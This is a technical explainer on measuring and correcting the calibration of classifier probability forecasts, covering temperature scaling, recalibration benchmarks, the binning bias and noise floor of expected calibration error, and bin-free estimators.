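Forecasters C and D knew which events were likely but stated their forecasts too strongly. A neural network can develop the same fault during training, even as its accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues documented this in 2017 with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in a hundred categories. They used 45,000 pictures for training, 5,000 for validation (guiding choices made during development) and 10,000 for the final test. The classifier was a 110-layer ResNet, then a leading type of image network, and it skipped some of its layers at random during training.

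Training lasted 500 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. At epochs 250 and 375, the researchers divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, by ten. Test error and test cross-entropy dropped at the first cut. Cross-entropy then began to rise, while test error fell further, from 29 to 27 per cent. The researchers rescaled the cross-entropy curve to fit it beside the error curve, so their graph shows that cross-entropy rose but not by how much.

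### Why the test loss rises

Training adjusts a network to lower its cross-entropy on the training pictures, and a large network eventually gets almost all of them right. Its cross-entropy on those pictures can still fall after that if it becomes more confident in its correct guesses. But the network also becomes more confident about new pictures, and it gets some of those wrong. Raising the confidence of a guess from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the cross-entropy for that picture by less than 0.1 if the guess is right and raises it by 2.3 if the guess is wrong.

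We can see the effect in a yes-or-no example that uses the two error rates from the experiment and invented confidences. Suppose a classifier gets every training example right, has the same confidence in all its guesses, and is wrong equally often when it guesses yes and when it guesses no.

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each guess | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.11 | 0.01 |
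| Test error | 29% | 27% |
| Test cross-entropy | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| Calibration part | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Refinement part | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| True calibration error | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Test cross-entropy rises by about two thirds even though the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Its refinement part falls along with the error rate, but its calibration part grows almost fivefold. The true calibration error also rises, so in this case both cross-entropy and calibration error worsen while accuracy improves.

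Cross-entropy and ECE gave opposite rankings for two of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100. A five-layer LeNet, an older and much smaller design, had an ECE of 4.9 per cent, against 16.5 per cent for an ordinary 110-layer ResNet, measured on the networks' top guesses with fifteen bins. The ResNet had the better cross-entropy, 1.50 against 1.66, because it got 28 per cent of the pictures wrong and the LeNet 45 per cent.

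ECE also grew when Guo and colleagues made a network deeper or wider, or when they reduced weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Adding weight decay kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. The researchers did not claim that these choices caused the miscalibration.

Some later networks don't have this problem. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping*, large models that see their training data only once are often well calibrated without any correction, because they have less opportunity to overfit. Miscalibration often returns when developers fine-tune such a model for a specific task, because they usually make several passes over a smaller data set.

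### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues' remedy, *temperature scaling*, corrects a trained network's confidence with a single number, the temperature $T$. For a yes-or-no forecast $f$, we first take its *logit*, the logarithm of the odds:

$$z=\ln\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

We then divide the logit by $T$ and turn the result back into a probability:

$$f'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

A forecast of 0.99 has a logit of $\ln 99=4.595$. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 2 gives 2.298, a forecast of about 0.909. Halving the logit takes the square root of the odds, so 99 to 1 becomes 9.95 to 1. Temperatures above 1 move forecasts towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them away from it.

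A developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. The training data would be a poor choice because the network gets nearly all of it right, so the best temperature there would make the forecasts even more extreme. The method assumes that future data will resemble the held-out data, which may not be true after a shift.

Changing only the temperature, to 2, turns forecaster C's forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.909 and 0.091. This lowers the true calibration error from 0.09 to 0.009 and the cross-entropy from 0.470 to 0.326, almost matching B's 0.325. For the invented classifier in the table above, the best temperature rises from about 2.5 earlier in training to 4.6 later. Guo and colleagues likewise found that the fitted temperature rose throughout training.

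Temperature scaling cannot change a yes-or-no classifier's accuracy. A forecast of 0.5 has a logit of zero, so it doesn't move, and every other forecast stays on the same side of 0.5. The forecasts also keep their order, so the AUC doesn't change. Accuracy stays the same for a network with many labels too, because dividing every label's score by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest. For yes-or-no forecasts, the refinement part of cross-entropy also stays the same, because forecasts that differed before scaling still differ afterwards. Any change in expected cross-entropy must therefore come from the calibration part.

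Four of Guo and colleagues' test results show the effect on both measures. The error rates are the same before and after scaling.

| Data and network | Error | ECE before | ECE after | Cross-entropy before | Cross-entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| CIFAR-100, 5-layer LeNet | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.8% | 6.63% | 1.84% | 0.337 | 0.274 |
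| Reuters news articles, eight topics | 3.0% | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.102 | 0.099 |

Scaling by a single number cut the ResNet's cross-entropy by 30 per cent, and the scaled ResNet beat the LeNet on both measures. On the Reuters articles, ECE rose slightly while cross-entropy fell. Those forecasts were already well calibrated, and Guo and colleagues thought that the choice of bins or their split of the data might have affected the result.

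They also tried *histogram binning*, which sorts forecasts into bins and replaces each one with the observed frequency in its bin. This cut the ResNet's ECE to 2.66 per cent, nearly as low as with temperature scaling. But it raised the error rate from 27.8 to 34.8 per cent and lowered cross-entropy only to 1.438.

### Choosing when to stop training

Developers often keep the version of a network that had the lowest cross-entropy on the validation data, a practice called *early stopping*. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and his co-authors argue that this is a compromise, because the calibration part and the refinement part usually reach their minima at different times. They tracked both parts while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, without weight decay, to exaggerate the effect. The calibration part reached its minimum while the refinement part was still falling, early in training,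 and neither was at its minimum at the epoch with the lowest cross-entropy.

Their remedy is to ignore calibration error when choosing which epoch's network to keep, and to correct it after training. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation data and record the remaining cross-entropy, which estimates the refinement part. They keep the network from the epoch with the lowest estimate and apply the temperature fitted there. That network may have a high cross-entropy before scaling, but much of the excess is miscalibration that the temperature removes.

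To measure the gain, they trained two networks ten times each on three sets of images. They applied temperature scaling with every stopping rule, so any difference came from the choice of epoch. On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered test cross-entropy from 1.015 to 0.983 for the ResNet and from 0.798 to 0.771 for a wider network, about 3 per cent each, with almost no change in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's cross-entropy fell from 0.161 to 0.154 and its accuracy rose from 94.6 to 95.1 per cent. The new rule produced almost no gain on photographs of house numbers.

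These gains are small compared with the 30 per cent that Guo and colleagues got from temperature scaling, though the networks and training methods were different. Berta and colleagues also tested the rule on tabular data, such as a bank's customer records. It helped on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 rows, but results on smaller ones were noisy. With few validation examples, the fitted temperature depends more on chance.

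The calibration part does not always reach its minimum first. The same paper analyses logistic regression, a much simpler model, and varies the strength of a penalty on large weights instead of the length of training. When only a few inputs are informative, the refinement part can reach its minimum at a stronger penalty than the calibration part. Minimizing the refinement part first and then recalibrating still gives the lower loss, by up to 25 per cent in some of the paper's calculations.

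### When one number is not enough

A single temperature can remove all miscalibration under certain conditions. Suppose half of all events happen. Among those that do, a model's logits follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and among the others they follow a bell curve with mean $-m$ and the same standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, the real log-odds of an event with logit $z$ are

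$$\ln\frac{e^{-(z-m)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(z+m)^2/2s^2}}=\frac{2m}{s^2}\,z.$$

The correct logit is therefore a fixed multiple of the model's own logit, and a temperature of $s^2/(2m)$ makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated.

If the base rate is not one half, Bayes' rule adds a constant, so the correct logit has the form $az+b$. Fitting both $a$ and $b$ is called *Platt scaling*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case where $b=0$. If the two bell curves have different widths, the correct logit also has a $z^2$ term, which gives *quadratic scaling*.

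The constant can matter a great deal. The earlier disease model forecast 0.8 and 0.2 where the real frequencies were 0.9 and 0.3. Its top guesses were perfectly calibrated, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. Platt scaling with $a=1.10$ and $b=0.67$ corrects both forecasts.

*CalArena* suggests that these extra terms help in practice. For yes-or-no forecasts, it compares 19 recalibration methods, and no recalibration, in 1,159 experiments, each pairing a model with a data set. Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling applied to logits, and a close relative called beta calibration most often beat the other methods on the Brier score. Temperature scaling ranked eleventh out of twenty by average improvement in the Brier score in both groups of tabular data, and twelfth for images.

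Temperature scaling is simple, but the benchmark points to better options for yes-or-no forecasts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, published a few months later, still calls it "the simplest and most effective" method. Temperature scaling did much better on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in a thousand categories, where it came third and a variant of it came first.

How much recalibration helps depends on the model. For older kinds of tabular model, such as random forests, no recalibration method consistently improved on the original forecasts. For image networks, the original forecasts did better than the recalibrated ones in fewer than a fifth of comparisons.

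The benchmark also shows that ECE can be a misleading guide to recalibration. The table gives average changes across 832 experiments with the older tabular models, with each method's rank out of twenty in brackets. Negative changes are improvements.

| Method | Change in ECE | Change in Brier score | Change in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | −0.009 (13) | −0.0036 (1) | −0.013 (6) |
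| Temperature scaling | −0.007 (18) | −0.0024 (11) | −0.013 (7) |
| Isotonic regression | −0.018 (5) | −0.0023 (12) | +0.162 (20) |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.024 (1) | +0.0044 (20) | +0.125 (18) |

Histogram binning came first on ECE and last on the Brier score. It gives the same forecast to every event in a bin, and ECE doesn't measure the information lost this way. The data sets vary so much that the 95 per cent confidence intervals for all four Brier changes include zero, but the improvement in ECE from histogram binning is well outside the margin of error.

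Isotonic regression replaces the forecasts with observed frequencies, using a step function that never decreases. It improved both ECE and the Brier score but had the worst cross-entropy of all. If none of the held-out events on the lowest step happened, it forecasts 0 for any later event that falls on that step. When such an event does happen, cross-entropy penalizes the forecast far more heavily than the Brier score does.

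## A perfectly calibrated model that scores badly on ECE

Every ECE in the tables above comes from a finite test set, where even a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating bias in calibration error estimation*, used a simulation to measure how far above. They fitted a smooth distribution to the confidences of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and drew 200 confidences from it. They marked each prediction right or wrong at random, using its confidence as the probability of being right, so the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. They then calculated ECE with 15 equal-width bins and repeated the procedure a million times.

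The ECE was systematically above zero. Roelofs and colleagues square each bin's gap, average the squares and take the square root. On that scale, the distribution they fitted implies an average of roughly 6 or 7 per cent. With absolute gaps, as in the usual definition of ECE, the average is about 1.7 per cent.

Nearly empty bins cause most of this. About 93 per cent of the confidences fall in the top bin, leaving about 13 guesses for the other 14 bins. A bin with a single guess at confidence 0.7 has a gap of 0.3 if the guess is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, however good the model is. Squaring gives these large gaps more weight, so the first figure is much higher.

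A perfectly calibrated model's score improves only slowly with more data. In a second set of simulations, on the same root-mean-square scale, such a model could still score 2 per cent on 5,000 cases. On 200 cases, a score of 12 per cent could mean a true error of 5 or 8 per cent, depending on how the forecasts were distributed.

### How large a gap chance produces

Take a bin with $n_m$ events, all given the forecast $p$ by a calibrated model. The number that happen varies like the number of heads in $n_m$ tosses of a biased coin. The observed frequency therefore has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_m}$. If the bin holds enough events, the frequency roughly follows a bell curve, whose average absolute distance from its centre is

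$$2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\approx 0.80\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}.$$

ECE averages these gaps over the bins. With $M$ bins of $n/M$ events each, a calibrated model has an expected ECE of about

$$0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}\times\big(\text{average of }\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big).$$

This is the *noise floor* of ECE. Quadrupling the number of events halves it, and quadrupling the number of bins doubles it.

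| Events | Forecasts near 0.07, 10 bins | Forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, 10 bins | Spread evenly, 40 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.046 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 500 | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| 5,000 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 50,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The floor also depends on how accurate the model is. The factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.5 for guesses that are right half the time, 0.3 for guesses that are right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.1 at 99 per cent. If two perfectly calibrated classifiers are tested on the same data, the more accurate one will tend to have the lower ECE, at least when the bins hold equal numbers of events. Equal-width bins complicate this because confidences crowd near 1. Roelofs and colleagues found the most crowding in networks trained on CIFAR-10, which were also the most accurate, and the least in networks trained on ImageNet. The data set affected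 the bias more than network design did.

The formula gives a noise floor of up to 1.4 per cent, with 15 bins, for a perfectly calibrated network that gets 28 per cent of Guo and colleagues' 10,000 CIFAR-100 test pictures wrong. Chance cannot explain the ResNet's ECE of 16.53 per cent before temperature scaling, but it could explain much or all of the 1.26 per cent afterwards.

### Why a shorter monitoring window looks worse

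Suppose 7 per cent of a hospital's patients return within a month of discharge, and a calibrated model forecasts each patient's risk. The hospital checks the model once a year on 5,000 patients, using ten bins with equal numbers of patients. If the forecasts are all close to 0.07, the expected ECE is 0.009. If the hospital instead checks ten times a year, on 500 patients each time, the expected ECE more than triples to 0.029, although neither the model nor the patients have changed. If the ten bins' forecasts are spread between 0.01 and 0.21, the two figures are only slightly lower, at about 0.008 and 0.026.

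Now suppose the model forecasts 0.09 for patients whose risk is 0.07, so its true calibration error is 0.02. In the yearly check of 5,000 patients, its expected ECE is 0.020, more than twice that of a calibrated model. In the short window of 500 patients, its expected ECE is 0.033, compared with 0.029 for a calibrated model, and a calibrated model exceeds 0.033 in about a quarter of such windows. Someone who compared the two checks without looking at their sizes would prefer the faulty model on 5,000 patients (0.020) to the perfect one on 500 (0.029). Comparing a small group of patients with a large one can mislead in the same way.

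Noise adds less to the ECE of a badly calibrated model because it can either raise or lower a large gap, and the two effects nearly cancel. When the true gap is zero, any deviation increases the absolute gap. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) also finds that the better calibrated a model is, the more its ECE depends on the amount of data. Recalibration is meant to bring models close to perfect calibration, where ECE is least reliable.

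Roelofs and colleagues also asked how large a miscalibration must be before a test can detect it. They allowed one false alarm in twenty and spread the forecasts evenly between 0 and 1. They needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a miscalibration of 2 per cent. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only miscalibrations above 10 per cent.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

ECE can also be too low, because binning can hide opposite errors within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes.

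Suppose a model forecasts 0.62 for half of its events and 0.78 for the other half. The first half happen 78 per cent of the time and the second half 62 per cent, so every forecast is off by 0.16. A single bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has a mean forecast of 0.70 and an observed frequency of 0.70, so its gap is zero however many events it contains. Bins of width 0.1 would separate the two groups and give a gap of 0.16 in each.

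These errors can't cancel in cross-entropy, because it doesn't use bins. The model's expected cross-entropy is 0.658, while always forecasting 0.70 would give 0.611. The model ranks the two groups in the wrong order, so its users would do better to ignore the difference between its forecasts.

In an unlimited population, binning can only lower the measured error. If $r$ is the real frequency behind a forecast $f$, then within any bin

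$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[r-f]\,\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,|r-f|.$$

ECE estimates the left side, and the true calibration error averages the right. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, by Kumar, Liang and Ma, proves this and shows how large the gap can be. For any fixed set of bins and any model whose forecasts vary continuously across the whole range, they construct a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their example, the forecasts are far too high in half of each bin and far too low in the other half.

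Their test on ImageNet suggests that cancellation also matters in practice. They recalibrated a network with Platt scaling and measured its calibration error on 25,000 pictures. With fifteen bins, the root-mean-square calibration error was about 0.02, and with finer bins it was at least twice that. Some of this rise may be noise, though, because finer bins add more sampling noise to the measured error as well as exposing hidden gaps.

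Adding or removing a single bin can move ECE from almost 0.5 to zero. Suppose a forecaster says 0.499 for events that never happen and 0.501 for events that always happen, and the two kinds of event are equally common. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5, so the two forecasts fall in different bins and ECE is 0.499. With nine or eleven bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and ECE is zero. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* describes this swing between odd and even numbers of bins and treats it as a sign of a deeper problem. Changing each forecast by 0.001, to 0.5, would make this forecaster perfectly calibrated.

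Finer bins can't solve the problem completely, because the real frequency might change between any two neighbouring forecasts. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts an earlier result to show how large the error can be. If a model can produce every forecast in some range around 0.5, then for any method of estimating the mean squared calibration error, there is a population in which the method is off by at least 0.125 on average, no matter how much data it uses. A useful estimate therefore needs an assumption about how smoothly the real frequency changes with the forecast. Estimators without bins, such as the one Chatterjee and Barber propose, need this assumption too.

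### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* notes that neural networks' confidences are mostly close to 1, so one or two of the usual 10 to 20 equal-width bins typically contribute most of the ECE. Its tests ranked several recalibration methods by calibration error, repeating the ranking with different numbers of bins, from 10 to 50. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.37 with equal-width bins and 0.59 with *equal-mass* bins, which hold equal numbers of events. A correlation of 1 would mean that the number of bins made no difference to the ranking.

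Roelofs and colleagues also found less bias with equal-mass bins. With equal-width bins, more data sometimes made the bias worse for the CIFAR networks. They suggest this may be because a larger sample is more likely to put a few guesses into low bins that would otherwise be empty, and a few guesses give a poor estimate of the frequency there.

For rare events, forecasts crowd near zero. In the hospital example with forecasts from 0.01 to 0.21, ten equal-width bins would put four fifths of the patients in the lowest bin and leave seven bins empty. Suppose all the patients in that lowest bin have a risk of 0.05, but the model gives half of them 0.02 and half 0.08. The bin's gap is zero because the average forecast is also 0.05, while equal-mass bins would show an error of 0.03 for these patients.

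Equal-mass bins have the opposite weakness. The top bin contains the highest tenth of the forecasts, however widely they are spread. If the model gives half of the patients in that bin 0.15 when their risk is 0.20, and the other half 0.27 when their risk is 0.22, the errors cancel. Equal-width bins would separate these two groups. The top bin matters most to a hospital that offers extra care only to high-risk patients, so it's worth dividing that bin further or plotting both kinds of bin side by side.

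Changing the bins cannot make up for a lack of events. If an outcome happens once in a thousand cases, a test set of 5,000 will contain about five events. With ten equal-mass bins of 500 cases, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.0012, which is higher than the base rate. A model that predicted zero risk for every case would have an expected ECE of 0.0010, slightly better than the calibrated model's.

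### Choosing the number of bins

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, report that researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins, without any consensus. More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They assume that the real frequency changes at most $L$ times as fast as the forecast. For equal-width bins, the expected distance between ECE and the true calibration error is then at most

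$$\frac{1+L}{M}+\sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2}{n}}.$$

The first term limits what cancellation can hide, and the second limits the effect of noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $M$ to zero gives

$$M=\big(2(1+L)\big)^{2/3}\left(\frac{n}{2\ln 2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The best number of bins therefore grows with the cube root of the sample size, and the bound on the estimate's error shrinks by the same factor. With eight times as much data, the best number of bins doubles and the bound halves. Futami and Fujisawa get the same rate for equal-mass bins.

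With $L=1$, the formula gives about 23 bins for 1,000 cases and 45 for 8,000. The bound is very loose, at 0.27 and 0.13, because it must hold in the worst case. The cube-root rule is a better guide to how the number of bins should grow with the number of cases than to the right number for a particular model. A perfectly calibrated model has no calibration errors to cancel out within a bin, so extra bins only add noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that four bins or fewer worked best in simulations of such models.

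Their own method, the *monotone sweep*, uses the data to choose the number of bins. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time until the observed frequency falls from any bin to the next, then goes back to the previous number of bins. They reason that a model trained with cross-entropy should give higher forecasts to events that happen more often, so a dip is probably noise.

For the ten forecasts scored by hand near the beginning, the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next with two, three or four equal-width bins. With five bins the frequencies are 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the sweep uses four bins and gives an ECE of 0.14. But Roelofs and colleagues recommend the sweep only with equal-mass bins, because it showed no advantage over other methods with equal-width bins.

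The choice of binning can change which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on ten trained networks, using both the sweep and 15 equal-width bins. For three of the networks, different methods scored best on the two measures. But the sweep has a weakness when the world changes. As they acknowledge, events with higher forecasts may happen less often than events with lower ones after a shift. The sweep would treat this dip as noise and merge the bins that revealed it.

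Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins by cross-validation, without requiring the frequencies to rise. They prove that computing ECE is equivalent to fitting a correction to the test data that moves all forecasts in a bin up or down by the same amount. An analyst can therefore tune the number of bins like any other machine learning setting, by fitting the corrections on part of the test data and keeping the number of bins for which the corrected forecasts best predict outcomes in the rest.

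### Subtracting the noise

Instead of avoiding noise, an analyst can estimate it and subtract it. This works most neatly for squared gaps. If a bin's true gap is $d$ and its real frequency is $r$, the expected squared gap in a sample is $d^2+r(1-r)/n_m$. The second term is pure noise, and the sample provides an unbiased estimate of it. In the compact form that Berta and colleagues give, the debiased squared error is

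$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\bar f_m-\bar y_m)^2-\frac{\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)}{n_m-1}\right].$$

Suppose the mean forecast in a bin of 50 patients is 0.07, and five of them return to hospital. The gap is 0.03 and its square is 0.0009. Subtracting the correction, 0.0018, gives a negative result, so the gap is smaller than chance would typically produce. If 50 of 500 patients return and the mean forecast is the same, the correction is only 0.0002, and most of the squared gap remains. Negative values have to stay in the sum because they balance the bins where chance made the gap too large.

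Meteorologists introduced this correction, and Kumar and colleagues showed that with it, the number of cases needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to the number of bins. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the debiased estimate was closer to the error measured on a larger data set, especially when there were many bins or few cases. For ECE with absolute gaps, they offer only a heuristic correction and don't prove that it works.

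Debiasing removes the average excess but not the variation between windows. In the hospital's window of 500 patients, the faulty model that forecasts 0.09 has a debiased squared error of 0.0004 on average, which is the correct value. But the estimate from a single window typically differs from that average by about 0.0007, so the hospital still couldn't tell this model from a calibrated one. Debiasing also can't detect errors that cancel within a bin. After debiasing, the model that forecast 0.62 and 0.78 would have an average error of zero.

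Roelofs and colleagues compared debiasing with their sweep, using equal-mass bins for both. The sweep had a smaller average bias (0.35 percentage points versus 0.50), most clearly in small samples. These results come from distributions fitted to image classifiers, so they may not hold for rare medical events.

### Cross-entropy and forecasts of exactly 0 or 1

Cross-entropy avoids both binning problems because it is an average of one loss per event. On fresh test data, having fewer cases makes the score noisier but doesn't change its expected value. If the hospital's calibrated model gives every patient 0.07, its expected cross-entropy is 0.254 for both the yearly and the shorter windows, with a typical deviation of 0.009 for 5,000 patients and 0.030 for 500. Cross-entropy loses this advantage if the hospital wants to measure the calibration part separately, because it then has to estimate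 the real frequency behind each forecast, as it does for ECE.

A wrong forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite loss, which is a practical problem because isotonic regression and language models both sometimes forecast exactly 0 or 1. To keep the average loss finite, software often *clips* the forecasts, raising any below a small value $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ and lowering any above $1-\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$, so the average depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

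Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts. Ninety-nine lie between 0.01 and 0.99 and have an average loss of 0.30. The last forecast is exactly 0, but the event happens.

| Clipping value | Loss for the last forecast | Cross-entropy of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.343 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.366 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 16.1 | 0.458 |
| $10^{-15}$ | 34.5 | 0.642 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite |

A rival model with a cross-entropy of 0.40 would score worse than this one at the first two clipping values and better at the others. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in every row, so the choice of $\varepsilon$ determines which model scores better. ECE barely changes, because the mistake can add at most 0.01 to it.

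A large clipping value can also distort the cross-entropy. If an event happens once in a thousand times and a model correctly forecasts 0.001, its expected cross-entropy is 0.0079. Clipping at 0.01 raises the forecast to ten times the correct value and the expected cross-entropy to 0.0146. It is better to limit the forecasts within the model, before anyone uses them, and to score the forecasts that users receive. If a model issues forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, a report can give how many of them were wrong, along with the cross-entropy at more than one clipping value.

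### What a report of ECE needs to state

An ECE of 0.03 could come from a perfectly calibrated model tested on 500 cases or from a miscalibrated one tested on 50,000. To tell these apart, a reader needs the number of cases, the number of events that happened, the number of bins and whether the bins have equal width or equal mass. Anyone reporting an ECE should also state whether the forecasts are for a fixed event or for the model's top guess, whether the gaps are absolute or squared, and whether the analyst subtracted noise. If the analyst used the data to choose the number of bins, the rule for choosing it should be reported too.

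The most useful addition to a reported ECE is the noise floor, the ECE that a calibrated model would get on the same test. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) gives the noise floor for a network that infers which ion channels a simulated nerve cell has. On 500 test cases, the network's ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.023, close to the noise floor, as its training data grew from 100 simulations to 100,000. Without the floor, a reader might think the remaining 0.023 was due to a fault in the network.

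That paper uses the bell-curve approximation derived above and warns that the floor may be too low for very small test sets. For a bin with one event and a forecast of 0.5, the formula gives 0.40, but the gap is always 0.50. A simulation avoids this problem. The analyst keeps the model's forecasts, draws new outcomes at random with those forecasts as the probabilities, and computes ECE with the same bins. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the average ECE and the range that chance alone would produce.

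For one of the hospital's short windows, a full statement might read, "The ECE for return within a month was 0.033, based on 500 patients, of whom 35 returned. We used ten equal-mass bins and absolute gaps, with no debiasing. A calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.029 and would exceed 0.04 about one time in twenty."

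## Seventeen estimators tested where the true calibration error is known

To find out which estimate of calibration error is best, we would need to compare each one with the true error. Real data don't contain the true error, because they record what happened and not how often it would have happened. Collecting more data doesn't help if no two forecasts are the same.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

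Suppose a model's forecasts are all very close to 0.5, but no two are identical. In one world, every event is a fair coin toss, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, someone tossed a coin in advance for every possible forecast value, and each event follows the result for its forecast. For example, every event with forecast 0.50013 might happen, and no event with forecast 0.50014. The true calibration error in this second world is about 0.5. Because no forecast repeats, the outcomes look like fair coin tosses in both worlds, and collecting more events doesn't help tell them apart.

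The mean squared calibration error is 0 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. Any estimator gives the same answer on average in both, so it must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them, which is the limit given in the last section.

Upper bounds have the same problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that an upper bound on the true calibration error that holds in, say, 95 per cent of samples, whatever the population, must usually be at least as large as the average distance between forecast and outcome. For a hospital model with forecasts close to 0.07 and a real risk of 0.07, that distance is 0.13, so the bound could not reliably fall below 0.13 however many patients the hospital had and however good the model was. Recalibration doesn't avoid this limit. According to *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025), a recalibration method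 can guarantee a low calibration error without assumptions only if its output usually moves in steps, as in histogram binning. Platt scaling can't have this guarantee because it gives a smooth curve.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, derive an upper bound on the calibration error that shrinks as the data grow. They assume a limit on the *total variation* of the curve of real frequency against forecast, meaning the sum of all its rises and falls. Assuming only that the curve is continuous is not enough, because a continuous curve can still swing up and down any number of times. The total variation is at most 1 if events with higher forecasts always happen at least as often as those with lower ones.

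They also suggest that people unwilling to assume this add a small random disturbance to every forecast before anyone uses it. This blurs the curve enough to limit its slope. With a disturbance of about 0.01, the real frequency can change at most 50 times as fast as the forecast. Ciosek and colleagues found that realistic disturbances hardly affected the classifiers' performance.

### Measuring miscalibration by removing it

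The calibration part of a proper score can be estimated without bins. Let $g$ be any rule that replaces a forecast $f$ with a new number $g(f)$, and let $r$ still be the real frequency behind the original forecast. The earlier decomposition gives the expected cross-entropy before and after the replacement. The refinement part is the same in both and cancels, so the improvement is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,f)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,g(f))\big].$$

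The first term is the calibration part. The second is the miscalibration that remains after applying $g$, which is never negative and is zero only if $g$ replaces every forecast with the true outcome frequency for that forecast. The calibration part therefore equals the score of the forecasts minus the score after the best possible recalibration, as *Rethinking Early Stopping* states. With any other recalibration, this difference underestimates the calibration part.

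Forecaster C's calibration part was 0.1445. Recalibrating with a temperature of 2 gives an estimate of 0.1440, while replacing every forecast with 0.5 gives −0.224.

In practice, an analyst has to learn $g$ from the test data and score it on different events. Otherwise, a rule that memorized the outcome for each forecast would reduce the cross-entropy to zero, and the whole loss would look like miscalibration.

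Cross-validation avoids this. The analyst divides the events at random into, say, five groups called folds, sets one fold aside and fits a recalibration to the other four. The analyst then measures how much this recalibration improves the score on the fold set aside, repeats the process for each of the other folds, and averages the improvements, weighting each fold by its size.

The result is, in expectation, a lower bound on the calibration part. The events in the fold set aside did not influence $g$, so $g$ is a fixed rule for them, and no fixed rule has an expected improvement greater than the calibration part. This is true for every fold, so it is also true for the average. A single estimate can still be too high by chance.

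Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, propose another estimator of the calibration part of cross-entropy. Its bias disappears as the data grow, but Berta and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed to err in only one direction.

### Calibration loss

The "calibration loss" that Ferrer and Ramos recommend applies the same idea. They measure miscalibration by how much recalibration improves the score, as a percentage of the original score, and they prefer to fit the recalibration on held-out data. In one speaker-verification test, ECE was only 0.2 per cent, but recalibration removed 16.7 per cent of the cross-entropy. For an image classifier on CIFAR-100, the top-guess ECE was 5.6 per cent, but recalibration removed only 0.8 per cent of the cross-entropy.

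The estimated calibration loss depends on the recalibration method. In a simulation with 400 cases, Ferrer and Ramos applied histogram binning to a perfectly calibrated model. With cross-validation, the binning overfitted and made the forecasts worse, so the calibration loss was negative. When they fitted and scored it on the same cases, the loss falsely indicated a calibration problem. A version of Platt scaling, which has far fewer parameters, gave correct results with both procedures.

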